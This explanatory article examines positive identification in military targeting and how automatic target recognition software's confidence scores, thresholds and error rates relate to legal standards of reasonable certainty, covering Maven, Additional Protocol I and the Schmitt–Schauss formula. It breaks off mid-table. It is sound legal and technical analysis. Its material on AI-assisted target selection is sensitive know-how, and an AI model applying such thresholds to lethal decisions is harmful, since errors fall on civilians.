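# Positive identification and confidence thresholds in machine target recognition

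## How people and machines identify targets

Positive identification is the requirement that an armed force be reasonably certain, before it attacks, that a proposed target is a legitimate military one. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software now does much of the searching that precedes this judgement, finding and classifying possible targets in sensor data. It gives each object it examines a numerical score and compares that score with a threshold someone set in advance. How far the score can support a claim of reasonable certainty matters because mistaking something else for a target can kill civilians or friendly troops, and missing a real target can let an enemy weapon survive to fire.

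Forces now make these decisions in very large numbers. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in Iran in the first 38 days of the war that began on 28 February 2026. That averages about one target every four minutes, day and night, although many people work in parallel. The forces were helped by an AI-enabled platform, the Maven Smart System.

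### From detection to attack

A surveillance aircraft can image a vehicle parked beside a tree line with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works through cloud and darkness. Software then handles the first steps of identification. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic three-stage design to a 1993 proposal by Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre. In the first stage, prescreening, the software quickly scans the whole scene and keeps small regions that might contain a target. In the second, discrimination, it analyses those regions more finely to separate real targets from natural clutter. In the third, classification, it extracts features from each remaining region, such as the pattern of its strongest radar reflections, and assigns the object a category or a specific model.

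The classifier's answer can be general or specific. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of a textbook on automatic target recognition (ATR), describes a tree of categories that the classifier descends as far as it can. It may identify an object as a T-72, a Soviet-designed tank, but be unable to tell which version. It might label the vehicle by the tree line a truck, a military truck or a specific type of missile launcher. No person has judged the vehicle at this point, though people chose the categories and the settings.

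People take over when the question becomes whether to attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Targeting* describes a "target" step for targets that appear during operations. Once an object has been identified and located, staff at an air operations centre check it against the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (ROE), which are orders on when and how a force may fight and can be stricter than the law. They also estimate collateral damage, match a weapon to the object and obtain approval. In the "engage" step that follows, somebody confirms that the object is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator. The manual does not specify who makes that confirmation.

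It is more definite about the authority to engage, which should sit with whichever command post has the best picture of the situation and a direct line to the weapon's operator. Commanders may pass that authority to an aircrew, along with criteria for releasing a weapon. For certain sensitive targets, that authority may rest above the joint force commander.

Planned targets go through a slower approval process. Under *JP 3-60* (2018), the US joint doctrine for targeting, the joint force commander or a delegate approves a prioritised list of targets, normally after a coordination board has reviewed it. The weapon may arrive hours or days after that approval.

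A pre-2023 edition of *JP 3-01*, the US joint doctrine for countering air and missile threats, separates three permissions: to assign an identity to an unknown contact, to prepare an attack on it (for example, by moving a fighter into position) and to fire. One unit may have permission both to prepare the attack and to fire, but firing is still a separate decision.

### What it is, whose it is, and whether a force may attack it

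That sequence involves three questions: what the object is, whose it is, and whether a force may lawfully attack it now. Sensors mostly help answer the first. A radar or an infrared camera records shape, heat and reflections, and software can often use these to tell a launcher from a lorry.

Ownership is harder to see, because a T-72 tank gives much the same image whoever drives it. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists the enemy T-72 and the NATO T-72 among the cases that do not fit neatly into a classifier's categories. Some equipment identifies friends directly. A friendly aircraft's transponder replies to a coded radio challenge, and ground units carry trackers that report their positions. But this equipment cannot identify enemies, because an aircraft or vehicle that sends no signal may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose set has failed. *JP 3-01* also allows identification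 by procedure, in which air defenders assume that an aircraft is friendly while it keeps to the agreed routes and heights, and may assume that it is hostile when it breaks the rules and nothing else identifies it.

Even a classifier that never mistook a truck for a launcher would not settle whether an attack is lawful, because that can depend on facts the image does not show. A truck carrying rockets can look the same as one carrying flour, and the crew of a real launcher may be surrendering. A building's outline can also stay the same when its use changes, as at Minab in Iran, where US intelligence maps did not show that part of a former military base had become a school.

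Engineers and soldiers also use the same words for different things, which makes the questions easy to confuse. In the ATR textbook, a "target" is any object of military interest, including commercial vehicles, and the word does not imply that anyone may attack it. "Identification" there commonly means placing an object at a very specific level of the category tree. In one programme for recognising people on foot, a person counted as identified once the software had determined that he was carrying a large weapon rather than lumber or a farm tool. In air-defence doctrine, identification means determining whether a contact is friendly or hostile.

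Combat identification means characterising a detected object well enough to decide whether to engage it. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* divides it into three levels: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, then what type of platform it is, then what its intent is. Intent can affect whether an attack is lawful, but lawfulness itself is not one of the levels.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

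Suppose a classifier gives a parked vehicle a confidence score of 0.8 for "missile launcher". The score is calibrated if about 80 percent of answers with that score are correct, which is not always the case. If the threshold is 0.7, the system declares a launcher, meaning it reports that the vehicle belongs to that target class. Some systems can also abstain and assign no class, which papers on automatic target recognition (ATR) call non-declaration. Abstaining differs from answering "not a launcher" because the vehicle remains unidentified, and somebody has to look again or let it go.

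A test with invented numbers shows how engineers count mistakes. The software examines 1,000 vehicles, 200 of which are launchers, and for simplicity it never abstains.

| What the vehicle really is | Software declares a launcher | Software does not |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher (200) | 180 correct detections | 20 misses |
| Other vehicle (800) | 40 false alarms | 760 correct rejections |

The detection rate is the share of real launchers that the software declares to be launchers (180 of 200, or 90%). The false alarm rate is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly declares to be launchers (40 of 800, or 5%). Precision is the share of declarations that are right (180 of 220, or about 82%). An officer who sees a declaration on the screen needs the precision, because the officer does not know whether the vehicle is really a launcher.

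Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among the objects the software examines, and this share varies by location. In a district with a lower base rate, where only 20 vehicles in 1,000 are launchers, the same system would find 18 launchers and raise 49 false alarms, assuming its detection and false alarm rates hold. About 27% of its declarations would be right.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. A system that labeled everything a target would have a perfect detection rate but would be useless. Engineers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold to produce a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve describes performance on one test set, and *Definitions and Performance Measures* cautions that a given threshold is not guaranteed to perform the same on new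 data.

Published false alarm rates also need careful interpretation, because engineers may divide the number of false alarms by area, time or number of images. In video, a single rock can count as 30 false alarms a second or only one, depending on the counting rule. To verify a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, testers would have to establish the truth about an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which the textbook calls unfeasible. Even on a test range, the "truth" in the left-hand column is usually the opinion of an image analyst who had good reference data.

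All these measures concern the type of object. If the class is "T-72" and the software labels a friendly army's T-72 as one, the tester records a correct detection. A crew that fires on that tank has still made a false attack, meaning an attack on an object wrongly identified as a lawful target.

### Three kinds of system

Forces use recognition software in three main ways. The most important difference among them is the person's role between the declaration and the attack.

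Some software proposes targets to a staff. The prominent American example is the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes it from Maven, the wider Pentagon programme. Maven began in 2017, when analysts could not keep up with drone video, and it includes automatic target recognition (ATR). The Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir, shows ATR results on one map with radar, intercepted signals and other feeds. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

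When a vision model finds a potential target in satellite or drone imagery, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Analysts review the label. A user can then select the object, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same interface. Klare adds that since late 2024 commanders have been able to use a large language model in the platform to generate target lists by category and rank them. A proposed target may therefore be based on an image, intercepted communications or stored intelligence, and it may have no confidence score from a vision model.

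Every US combatant command already had the platform in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that it had more than 50,000 users in May. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 by extending a growth rate that Palantir claims, so Stanley's figure is more reliable. It is less clear whether all the commands can use the latest features. According to *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director in fresh push* (2026), DefenseScoop asked a Pentagon official about this in August, but the official did not say.

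None of these figures measures how often an identification was right. Stanley credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling the 13,000 strikes, but doesn't give an error rate or say what share of the targets recognition software found first. CSIS asserts that the platform speeds up decisions without making analysis less rigorous. Its most striking evidence is about speed and manpower. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 soldiers performed as well as an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff.

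Officers are supposed to review every target before a strike. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the time they have to do this is "exceedingly small".

In other systems the recogniser is inside the weapon. A person decides to launch, and the seeker, the sensor and software in the weapon's nose, selects the object to hit. Britain's Brimstone missile can search for vehicles with its own radar, and Norway's Naval Strike Missile uses infrared to compare ships with a stored library. Before launching such a weapon, a person has to determine who owns each object the seeker might find and whether attacking it would be lawful. The usual engineering measures may not reflect this responsibility. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives one simple formula for the chance that a single shot kills its target. The formula multiplies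 the probability of detecting the target, the probability of a hit, and the reliabilities of the missile and the weapon, but has no term for hitting something else.

Several armed forces field missiles of this kind in 2026, but their total number is hard to establish. Stanley mentions that Ukraine's model of war involves producing millions of drones a year, but that figure does not show how many carry recognition software. He also describes Swarm Forge, a semi-autonomous swarm programme, as still under test in May.

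Air defence systems use a logic tree to classify each track, a moving contact followed by radar, as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The evidence includes transponder replies, point of origin and whether an aircraft is obeying the airspace rules. Patriot missile batteries and warships with the Aegis combat system can classify tracks automatically. Aegis equips the US Navy's destroyers and the ships of several allies, and more than a dozen countries operate Patriot, but this does not show how often crews leave automatic identification switched on.

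According to *JP 3-01*, the automatic function reduces the crew's workload and speeds up identification in a crowded sky. The dangers it lists are friendly fire, attacks on civilians, and enemy aircraft escaping attack because they are mislabeled. The doctrine leaves the balance to the commander, who may accept a less certain method of identification and a greater risk to friendly aircraft during a mass attack to stop a missile from getting through.

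## What positive identification requires

Positive identification (PID) addresses the old problem of weapons that can reach further than the people firing them can see. American fighters over Vietnam carried radar-guided missiles with a range well beyond eyesight, but the rules usually required their crews to identify an aircraft by sight before shooting at it. Marchant (2019), in *Know Your Enemy*, a doctoral thesis on intelligence standards in targeting, dates the US military's use of the phrase to the late 1980s, citing the official investigation of the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter in July 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

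The *Vincennes* captain's difficulty was partly legal. Neutral ships and aircraft keep their right of passage when states are close to war but not in it, yet a warship may have to fire first to survive. The international lawyer D. P. O'Connell wrote in 1984 that identification in self-defence is hardest in those conditions. A 1989 article from the U.S. Naval Institute applied his point to the *Vincennes*, and its author also blamed airlines in the Gulf for refusing to take some responsibility for avoiding danger.

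In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots could not release a weapon unless they had positively identified the target, according to the Pentagon's report to Congress, quoted in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019). Tank crews could destroy a vehicle at distances where they could not tell whose it was, so gunners decided whether to fire largely from what they knew about where friendly units were, or should have been.

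Friendly fire accounted for 17% of the 615 Americans killed or wounded in the 1991 Gulf War, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire*. An earlier Army study of 269 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam had put the usual share at under 2%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because Iraqi forces inflicted so few casualties that any friendly fire made up a large share of the total. But it alarmed the Pentagon, and the problem remained eight years later. An Army major working on combat identification said that "our weapons can kill at a greater range than we can identify a target" (Garamone, 1999, *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*).

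### The rules of engagement cards

When US forces went into Afghanistan and Iraq, commanders carried positive identification (PID) over to ground combat. The rules of engagement card for land forces in Iraq in 2003 required PID before any engagement and defined it as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". A soldier without PID had to contact the next higher commander for a decision.

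The definition requires more than a pilot's judgement that an aircraft is hostile. "Legitimate military target" is a legal conclusion, so it depends on who owns the object and whether it can lawfully be attacked, as well as what type of object it is. The definition provides no method for reaching that conclusion and no measure of how much certainty is reasonable.

The rules were deliberately brief because soldiers cannot consult a card in a crisis and have to know them already. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter from a handbook for American military lawyers, advises drafters to put one idea in each sentence and to avoid qualified language.

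What a soldier must identify depends on the authority under which he is using force. Once an authorised official has declared a force hostile, US troops must establish that a person is a member of it. They may then attack him without waiting for him to do anything threatening, unless he is surrendering or is out of action through wounds or sickness. Against anyone else, troops look for a hostile act or for hostile intent, which means a threat of imminent force, though "imminent" need not mean immediate. At a checkpoint, barriers, signs, lasers and warning shots slow an approaching car, and the driver's reaction to them gives the soldier evidence of the driver's intent.

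A PID rule adopted for a mission also does not limit a unit commander's right and duty to defend the unit. The standing US rules of 2005, which the Department of Defense (2023) released with parts withheld, are designed to be permissive, so commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it needs higher approval or is specifically restricted. A PID requirement is one such restriction, and it applies to attacks made to accomplish the mission.

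Lawyers have criticised the wording almost from the start. Schmitt and Schauss, who taught these rules to American and allied forces, object to the word "positive" because it suggests a fixed threshold, while what the law requires varies with the situation. Marchant finds a similar tension in "reasonable certainty". "Reasonable" sounds like flexible legal language, but she quotes John Merriam's 2016 article *Affirmative Target Identification* for the view that "certainty" gives the phrase "the character of quantum", meaning it seems to call for a specific amount. She also cites Michael Adams and Ryan Goodman, who think the phrase could require either clear and convincing evidence or something closer to proof beyond reasonable doubt, which are quite different standards in court.

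Scholars also disagree about whether PID is law. Schmitt and Schauss, citing Merriam, say that its wide use by the United States and its allies does not show that states accept a particular level of certainty as a legal duty. Marchant is more open to the idea. Israel used "reasonable certainty" for its attacks in Gaza in 2014, and she suggests that steady tightening of ROE by several states could be the start of a legal norm. Schmitt and Schauss seem to have the stronger case, because custom becomes law only when states act from a sense of legal obligation, and governments often tighten ROE for political reasons. Marchant herself calls it hazardous to infer state practice from ROE.

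### The law on doubt and verification

The legal basis for PID is mostly in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The central rule is distinction, under which armed forces must direct their operations only against military objectives and so must tell those objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects.

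Three provisions bear on uncertainty:

- Article 50(1) covers people. In case of doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must consider that person to be one.
- Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that they are not in military use.
- Article 57(2)(a)(i) covers effort. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects.

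The verification rule covers checking a target, and the doubt rules cover any uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose a house held weapons last month and a drone could watch it for another hour. If waiting is practicable, the verification rule requires the staff to use the drone. If they still don't know after the hour whether the weapons are there, the relevant doubt rule determines what happens next.

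Even a well-identified object may fail the treaty's two-part test for a military objective. It must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying or capturing it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross later. Everyone can agree that it is a bridge and that the enemy will use it, and still be unsure whether destroying it would make any difference.

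Identifying people as targets involves other uncertainties. An armed man walking towards an insurgent camp may belong to the group or may carry a weapon because the area is lawless. Someone digging beside a road may be planting a bomb. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, so the attacker has to be right about both the act and its timing. Lawyers also disagree about which members of armed groups may be attacked. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would allow attacks only on members with a continuous combat role, while the US government, Schmitt and Schauss would allow attacks on any member. Under the ICRC's reading, an analyst must therefore also establish that the member has such a role.

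Read literally, the doubt rules would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained. Schmitt and Schauss reject this reading because states have never fought that way. The drafters did not specify how much doubt rules out an attack. Belgium and Britain proposed that the presumption of civilian status hold until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that a person was about to commit a hostile act, and Australia proposed that it hold until the person's status was otherwise established. The conference adopted neither version. Delegates also argued over an exception for buildings in zones where troops were in contact with the enemy. Its supporters feared that soldiers would ignore a rule that put them at too much risk.

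The minimum standard of evidence is less disputed. Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf, who took part in the conference, conclude in their commentary that attackers must act honestly on the information they have and not on mere speculation. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* similarly prohibits attacks based on hypothetical or speculative considerations. How much evidence an attacker needs beyond that minimum remains unsettled.

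Sari (2026) divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, determining the object's legal status, and identifying which individual person or object is the target. He argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object selected, so nobody can fully meet it when activating an autonomous weapon that has not yet selected a target. On this view, a crew that launches a missile with its own target-seeking radar cannot rely only on having correctly described the type of vehicle it wants to hit.

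### How states read the doubt rule

Britain reads "doubt" as "substantial doubt". Under its 2004 military manual, commanders first assess the information reasonably available to them from all sources. They must treat the person as a civilian only if substantial doubt remains after that. The manual adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. France made a similar statement when it joined the treaty.

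Schmitt and Schauss point out that under the British caveat, how much doubt is permissible depends partly on military danger. A patrol under fire may therefore act on evidence that would not justify a planned strike. This reading obviously appeals to soldiers, but it also lets the risk to the attacker weigh against a presumption meant to protect civilians.

The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities also makes the standard depend on context, though it gives the civilian more weight. Attackers need to be as certain as they reasonably can be in the circumstances. They should consider the intelligence they have, the urgency, and the harm a mistake could cause their own forces or protected people. The ICRC's earlier study of customary law warns that nobody may automatically attack a person who merely looks dubious.

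Groups of experts have done little to narrow down how much doubt should prevent an attack. A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare defined it as whatever doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back in similar circumstances. An investigator can apply that test after an attack, but it gives a pilot little help beforehand. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on cyber operations, called the level of doubt "unsettled". Scholars have proposed graded scales in which the certainty required depends on the target and the consequences of a mistake.

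The United States used to reject the presumption of civilian status. In the 2016 edition of its *Law of War Manual*, the Defense Department denied that the treaty's rules for cases of doubt reflected customary law. Under the manual, commanders had to decide in good faith on the information available, but they did not have to start by assuming that a person or object was civilian. Schmitt and Schauss thought the department was wrong about customary law.

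The department changed its position in July 2023. Under its revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The rule therefore requires evidence that a target is military, but it leaves unclear how much, because "indicates" could mean anything from a fair suggestion to near proof. Commanders can no longer treat a missing or inconclusive identification as permission to attack, but two commanders may still reach different decisions when they have an ambiguous radar image and some intelligence.

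Allies can also differ within a single operation. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), includes a civilian presumption for objects but not for persons, and Schmitt and Schauss note that the United States entered no reservation against it. Italy entered a reservation about the positive identification of targets. Germany entered one stating that striking something on a no-strike list is not always unlawful, because states may list a site for policy reasons alone. A coalition officer therefore needs to know whether a rule comes from the treaty, the alliance or a national government.

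### Near certainty and air defence orders

In May 2013 the Obama administration set a stricter standard for counterterrorism strikes outside the United States and areas of active hostilities, in countries such as Yemen and Somalia. It required near certainty that the terrorist target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. It also required that capture be infeasible. PID as the Iraq card defined it covers only the target, so even if an analyst identified a militant leader with certainty, a strike could still fail the 2013 test because of an unidentified passenger in his car.

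The standard was policy, so each administration could change it. President Trump's 2017 rules kept near certainty that civilians would not be harmed as the default, but let plans for particular countries depart from it. In October 2022, President Biden restored the requirement of near certainty about the target and about avoiding harm to civilians. In February 2025, CBS News reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had relaxed the limits on strikes and given commanders more freedom over whom to attack. The administration did not publish a new standard of certainty at the time.

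Air defence crews work under a different kind of order, which determines in advance whether they may fire at an unidentified contact. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at contacts identified as hostile under the rules of engagement. Under "weapons free", they may fire at any contact not identified as friendly. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or when specifically ordered to.

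If an airliner's transponder fails, a crew under "weapons tight" must hold fire unless something wrongly marks the airliner as hostile. Under "weapons free", the lack of a friendly reply can be enough to expose it to attack, although the law on verification and doubt still applies. The same recognition software would therefore need testing for different mistakes under each order. The main danger under "weapons tight" is wrongly calling a friend or civilian hostile, while under "weapons free" failing to recognise either can be just as deadly.

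### Rules that name the means

Some rules define identification by the evidence used and leave out the degree of belief. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff have used both this kind of definition and one based on degree of belief in successive editions of an instruction on collateral damage. Marchant quotes the 2009 edition, in which positive identification was the "reasonable certainty" that an object of attack, defined by its function and location, was a legitimate military target under the law of war and the rules of engagement.

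The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) removed the reference to certainty and the target's legal status from the definition of positive identification. It defines the term as an identification derived from observing and analysing a target's characteristics. The methods listed include visual recognition, electronic support systems (which detect and analyse emissions such as radar signals), coded friend-or-foe equipment and techniques for recognising a target that does not cooperate. One passage also lists devices that collect biometric data from people.

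An order that specifies how a target must be identified can be easier to follow under pressure than one that requires "reasonable certainty". For example, the rules of engagement may require visual identification, or an electronic signature confirmed by a second independent source. A pilot knows whether he has seen the aircraft, and an investigator can later check whether he did. Reasonable certainty is harder to check because it is a judgement.

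A rule that names the means of identification does not ensure that the evidence is good. Suppose two sources each mistake a civilian truck for a launcher 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1% of the time. If both rely on the same outdated database, both could be wrong 10% of the time, and the crew would still meet a two-source requirement. Likewise, a recogniser could satisfy an "electronic identification" rule whether its error rate was high or low, because the rule sets no limit on errors.

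ROE drafters can choose among these approaches. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) is an unclassified menu of rules that any state can adapt for exercises or real operations. It has separate series for "Identification of Targets", for engaging military objectives and hostile forces, and for air-to-air engagements. It deliberately includes multiple, often inconsistent options because states differ in their treaties and policies. The handbook is a drafting aid, so including an option does not show that any force has adopted it.

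### The first question in a collateral damage estimate

US procedure puts PID at the start of the estimate of civilian harm. Under the Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction, staff must answer five questions before engaging any target:

1. Has PID of the target been established?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission?
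4. If not, how many civilians and non-combatants would the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Would that harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

The process stops without positive identification (PID). The specialist who estimates the damage does not normally make the identification but should confirm that someone has. The instruction calls for PID twice, during target development and again before the engagement. The second check gives staff a chance to catch changes since the first.

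Confirming that the target is a valid military one is a separate check, made two steps later against the law of war, the ROE and the commander's objectives. Failing this check also stops the process. The 2015 procedure therefore separates what the object is from whether the force may attack it, which the Iraq card had combined in one sentence. This suits recognition software better, because the software might contribute to the first check without appearing to have settled the second.

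The order of the questions matters because the later ones assume the first was answered correctly. Staff draw a hazard area around the target, look for civilian objects inside it and choose a weapon that reduces the danger to them. If the target is a family home mistaken for a command post, the collateral damage estimate can be low even though the attack kills everyone in the house. In a footnote to the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff attribute most collateral damage incidents to misidentified targets, citing feedback from operations, but they give no figures.

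The method is much more exact about where a weapon will land than about what the target is. Its basic measure of delivery error is the radius around the aim point within which 90% of munitions should fall. A similar radius describes the error in the target's location. Staff combine the two by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 6 and 8 metres would give a total of 10 metres. The method has no corresponding term for the chance that the coordinates are correct but the target has been misidentified.

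The procedure does include some safeguards for cases of doubt. Analysts must warn the commander of added risk if they cannot base the estimate on imagery less than 90 days old. When they do not know whether people near a target are voluntary or involuntary human shields, they must apply the more restrictive rule and count those people as protected. The Joint Chiefs required this protective assumption for human shields eight years before the Pentagon's legal manual adopted a general one.

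These checks are weaker when an opportunity will not last. An aircrew, a forward observer or a controller on the ground can then make a "field" estimate, usually spoken aloud. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a degraded mode with increased risk and recommend documenting it for later review. Combatant commands set their own procedures and requirements for positive identification, so the evidence needed for the same kind of target may differ between theatres.

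### The boat or the people aboard

In September 2025, US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that officials said were smuggling drugs. The attacks killed most of the people on board. They raised the question of whether the "proposed target" is the vessel or each person aboard, which the usual PID definition leaves open.

The government held that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict, meaning one against armed groups and not another state. In a notice to Congress, the administration said the enemy was drug cartels it had designated as terrorist organisations, and it described people killed in the strikes as unlawful combatants. Officials also said intelligence had tied the boats to drug smuggling.

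After a closed briefing in October 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said Pentagon officials had told members that they did not need to positively identify the individuals on a vessel, only to show a connection to a designated organisation or an affiliate. In December, NBC News reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, who oversaw the first strike, had told lawmakers that all 11 people it killed were on a list of individuals the military could lawfully target. Both accounts can be true, because Bradley was speaking about one strike and the officials in October were describing what they thought the rules required.

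An attacker needs to establish a person's status or conduct, meaning that the person belongs to the enemy's forces or is taking a direct part in the fighting. This does not require a name, and soldiers lawfully fire at enemy troops whose names they will never know. Having someone's name and address on file does not establish either status or conduct.

Identifying a vessel as a warship largely establishes the status of its crew, because a warship is a military objective by its nature and its crew are mostly combatants. It is harder to infer the crew's status from a civilian boat, which becomes a military objective only through its location, use or purpose. If the boat were carrying rockets to an armed group, attackers might lawfully target it, but commanders would still have to count any civilians aboard when judging whether the expected harm was excessive.

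Cocaine has a weaker link to military action than rockets do, because the argument depends on drug money funding the fighting. The United States accepts attacks on objects that sustain a war effort more readily than some of its allies do. Even if that argument made the cargo a lawful target, it would not make a hired boatman a fighter. Someone with a "connection" to a designated group could be a commander, a man paid for one trip or a passenger. *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025) states the legal rule that calling civilians combatants does not change their status.

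If the armed conflict is real, identifying the vessel is not enough to make the people aboard lawful targets. Under Article 50(1), those whose status remains in doubt are civilians for the purpose of the attack, and they are also presumed to be protected under the Pentagon's 2023 manual. A lawful attack would require much more than showing a connection. The boat itself would have to be a military objective, the commander would have to have taken feasible precautions, and the expected harm to those people could not be excessive.

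Many international lawyers reject the claim that there was an armed conflict. If they are right, the rules for police would apply, and these allow lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. Perfectly identifying the boat, its cargo and every smuggler aboard would not be enough to make a missile strike lawful.

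## Whether reasonable certainty can be a number

The Iraq card attached no probability to "reasonable certainty", and the Pentagon's 2023 manual attaches none to "indicates". Recognition software, however, needs a numerical threshold. If an engineer asks a military lawyer what probability amounts to reasonable certainty, the lawyer will usually say that it depends. Legal scholars were arguing over that answer years before Maven began.

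### One threshold or a moving one

A few authorities treat the required certainty as fixed. The Netherlands gives a person the benefit of any uncertainty until there is proof to the contrary. Spain and the Special Court for Sierra Leone apply similar tests, according to legal scholar Adil Haque's Just Security essay *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*. Read literally, the Dutch test would require a probability of 1. No sensor or informant can supply that, so any usable fixed threshold would have to be lower.

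Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, sets the threshold much lower, at a preponderance of the evidence, which in court means more likely than not. She prefers this to a test of what the soldier reasonably believes, because tests of belief raise conceptual and practical problems. She also argues that the threshold should not be raised on the ground that killing is worse than letting die, because that would count the same consideration twice.

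A fixed threshold is easy to teach and to program, and it protects a civilian equally whoever the attacker mistakes him for. The main objection is that armies often fire artillery at places where intelligence suggests the enemy will be, such as a likely assembly area, although nobody has seen anyone there. In *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component* (2012), Corn, a former US Army officer and law-of-war adviser, argues that a single demanding standard, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt, would make this kind of fire impossible.

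Most authorities therefore let the standard vary with the circumstances. The Pentagon's revised manual lists four factors that may be relevant: the time and resources reasonably available, the risk to civilians from a wrong decision, the risk to friendly forces, and the military advantage expected. Michael Schmitt welcomed the list in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023). He thinks a single threshold oversimplifies the law, and that attackers may accept more uncertainty as the value of the target rises.

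### A formula for confirming a target

Schmitt had already put that idea into algebra with Michael Schauss. In the formula that Schmitt and Schauss propose, an attack passes the identification test when

VDE × PDE > VUH × PUH

The left side is the value of the effect the attacker wants, multiplied by the probability of achieving it. The right side is the value placed on the harm to civilians or civilian objects if the target has been misidentified, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Each probability breaks down further:

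PDE = PTI × PKD × NKD

PUH = PTM × PKD

The table defines the terms and applies them to two suspects, each thought to be inside a building. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes the person inside is either the suspect or a civilian.

| Term | Meaning | Senior commander | Ordinary fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDE | Value of the desired effect | 10 | 1 |
| PTI | Probability that the identification is right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
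| PKD | Probability that the attack kills or damages as intended | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NKD | How closely that death or damage is linked to the desired effect | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| VUH | Value placed on the unintended harm | 5 | 5 |
| PTM | Probability that the target is really a protected person or object | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| | Left side | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| | Right side | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The evidence of identity is equally good in both cases, but only the attack on the commander passes.

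VDE measures an effect on the fighting, so a target has no fixed value. Destroying a communications centre achieves less if the enemy has a backup. NKD is included because killing a leader may not disrupt a group that can replace him quickly, although NKD could be close to 1 if the attacker only needs a few hours of confusion. PKD is usually the same on both sides for people, but it can differ for buildings. If staff choose a weapon for a hardened bunker and the building is really a house, the weapon is more likely to destroy it.

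The formula covers only the risk of attacking the wrong thing. If PTI were 1, the right side would be zero, but the attacker would still have to judge whether the harm to bystanders was excessive.

Schmitt and Schauss intend their formula to show which considerations bear on each other, and they warn repeatedly against calculating with it. They write that treating it as a mechanical test would "badly distort our intent", because nobody can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically or work out precisely how certain it is. They call their ideas tentative and leave the reasonable commander to decide how much certainty is enough.

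For this reason they object to the word "positive" in positive identification (PID), since under their approach the certainty required differs between the commander and the fighter. They also object to rules of engagement (ROE) using PID to impose policy requirements stricter than the law, because soldiers may then misunderstand what the law requires. Their objection to the word would also apply to software that used one threshold for every vehicle, regardless of its military importance.

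The formula has a weakness when the target is very valuable. Suppose the commander is worth 20 instead of 10, and the probability that he is the man in the building is 0.4. The left side is again 3.6, and the right side rises to 2.7. The formula permits the attack even though the man inside is more likely to be a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss do accept that a very valuable target may justify attacking despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification".

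Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, had already made this objection to balancing approaches in general. He argued that they would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. The objection is serious, and the ban on attacks based on speculation, which Schmitt and Schauss also accept, does not fully answer it, because a 0.4 probability that someone is a lawful target can rest on solid evidence.

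### Four standards from search law

Corn avoids assigning values to targets. He borrows from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. American courts require more information as the intrusion becomes more serious, so a police officer needs less to stop and frisk someone than to search a house. Corn would likewise require more information for an attack as the proposed target looks less like an ordinary military one.

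| Proposed target | Standard | What the commander needs |
|---|---|---|
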